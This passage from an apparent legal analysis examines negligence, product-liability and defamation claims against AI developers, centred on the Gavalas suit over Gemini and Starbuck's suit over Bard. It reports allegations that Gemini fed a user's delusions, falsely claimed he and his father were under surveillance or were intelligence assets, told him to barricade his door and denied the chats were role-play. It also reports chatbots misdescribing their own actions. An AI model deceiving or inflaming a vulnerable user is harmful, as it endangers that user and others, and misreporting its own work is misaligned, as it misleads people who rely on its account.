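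Critics of the ruling can cite many cases in which courts dismissed negligence and product claims against media companies over speech that allegedly led a minor to suicide or homicide. The company's defence relied on these precedents and on the public's right to receive speech, according to *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank. If the First Amendment protects a chatbot's output, most injury claims would probably fail unless they met the very demanding test for incitement to violence, according to AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*.

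Those precedents mostly concern works that reached many people in the same form. Gemini's messages went to one man and responded to what he was doing that day, so they were more like advice than a film. But a private letter is also speech, so audience size alone can't settle the question.

Congress could settle part of this. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. But no statute can override the First Amendment, so companies could still raise the speech defence.

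#### Could Google have foreseen it?

The 38 "sensitive query" flags alleged in the complaint matter because they concerned this user in particular, whereas any large company could foresee that some of its users would be ill or suicidal. Google could answer that an automatic flag doesn't mean anyone at the company knew about him, but it would then face an awkward question about what the flags were for.

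The family must also prove causation. AEI points out that many factors influence a suicide, and Gavalas was facing a criminal charge and the end of his marriage. But negligence law doesn't usually require a single cause, so the family would have to show that Gemini contributed enough to his death, even if other troubles did too.

Google describes the conversations as a lengthy fantasy role-play, so it might also argue that he misused the product. If he asked for a thriller and then took knives to a real storage centre, a jury might put much of the blame on him. But misuse is a weak defence when a company can foresee it, and people often role-play with chatbots. The defence would be weaker still if the jury believed that he had asked Gemini whether this was a role-play and it had said no.

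#### Is a crisis referral enough?

In its motion, Google relies on Gemini's repeated referrals to a crisis line, including in one of the last exchanges. Beck reports that, according to the motion, Gemini also tried to end the conversation for Gavalas's safety, and he replied that it had misinterpreted him. This gives Google some support because it suggests that a safeguard worked until the user objected, but it also suggests that the safeguard was easy to get around.

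A judge deciding a motion to dismiss normally assumes that the facts alleged in the complaint are true. The referrals may therefore matter little until later in the case, unless the judge considers the chat logs that the complaint quotes.

At a trial, the hotline referrals would be evidence that Google took some care. It would be harder to decide whether they made up for Gemini's other messages. A swimming pool owner who puts up a "no diving" sign and then urges a guest to dive may not have met his duty. On the last morning, Gavalas heard noises outside and asked whether "they" were watching him, and Gemini allegedly told him to barricade his door. Giving him a hotline number would not correct the suggestion that he was in danger.

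SB 243 doesn't resolve this either. It requires companies to maintain a protocol to prevent harmful content, and a referral is only one part of that protocol, so a company couldn't comply just by showing a hotline number. But the text leaves unclear whether a company breaks the law when its protocol fails in a single conversation.

Other courts may answer some of these questions first. In February 2026 a California court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI, some alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over Soelberg's killing of his mother and his own death. That ruling was about overlapping state cases and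 didn't decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

### Why defamation law fits poorly

Defamation law compensates people for false statements that damage their reputation. On 24 July 2026, Delaware judge Meghan Adams let the conservative activist Robby Starbuck proceed with a defamation suit against Google over Bard, the predecessor of Gemini. The suit alleges that Bard made false sexual assault accusations against him and linked him to a white supremacist. Adams called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but relied on ordinary precedents in her ruling, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

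Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built bias against him into the model, and his source is the chatbot itself. Before either side had gathered evidence, Adams wouldn't rule out that an AI tool can "review and understand its own programming". That caution is reasonable so early in a case, but research on language models counts against the theory. Claude has described doing sums by a method it didn't use, and ChatGPT told Brooks about a review it couldn't start. Bard may likewise have described its own design without actually checking it.

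Starbuck's reputation could suffer if other people asked Bard about him. The same was true of the Australian mayor in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), who considered suing OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely claimed that he had gone to prison for bribery. But only Gavalas read Gemini's claim that he was under federal investigation. Defamation requires that a statement reach someone other than its subject, so his family would need another legal theory for that claim. The statement "I ran the plate" may not, by itself, defame anyone.

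Jonathan's father, Joel, might have a better defamation case. Gemini allegedly made a false statement about him to another person when it told Jonathan that Joel was a foreign intelligence asset. Ani also told Hourican that a real company in Northern Ireland was following him. Joel or the company would still have to prove that the developer was at fault, and a court may award little for damage to a reputation in one user's eyes. The greater danger was that the user would turn up with a weapon, and defamation law wasn't designed to compensate for that.
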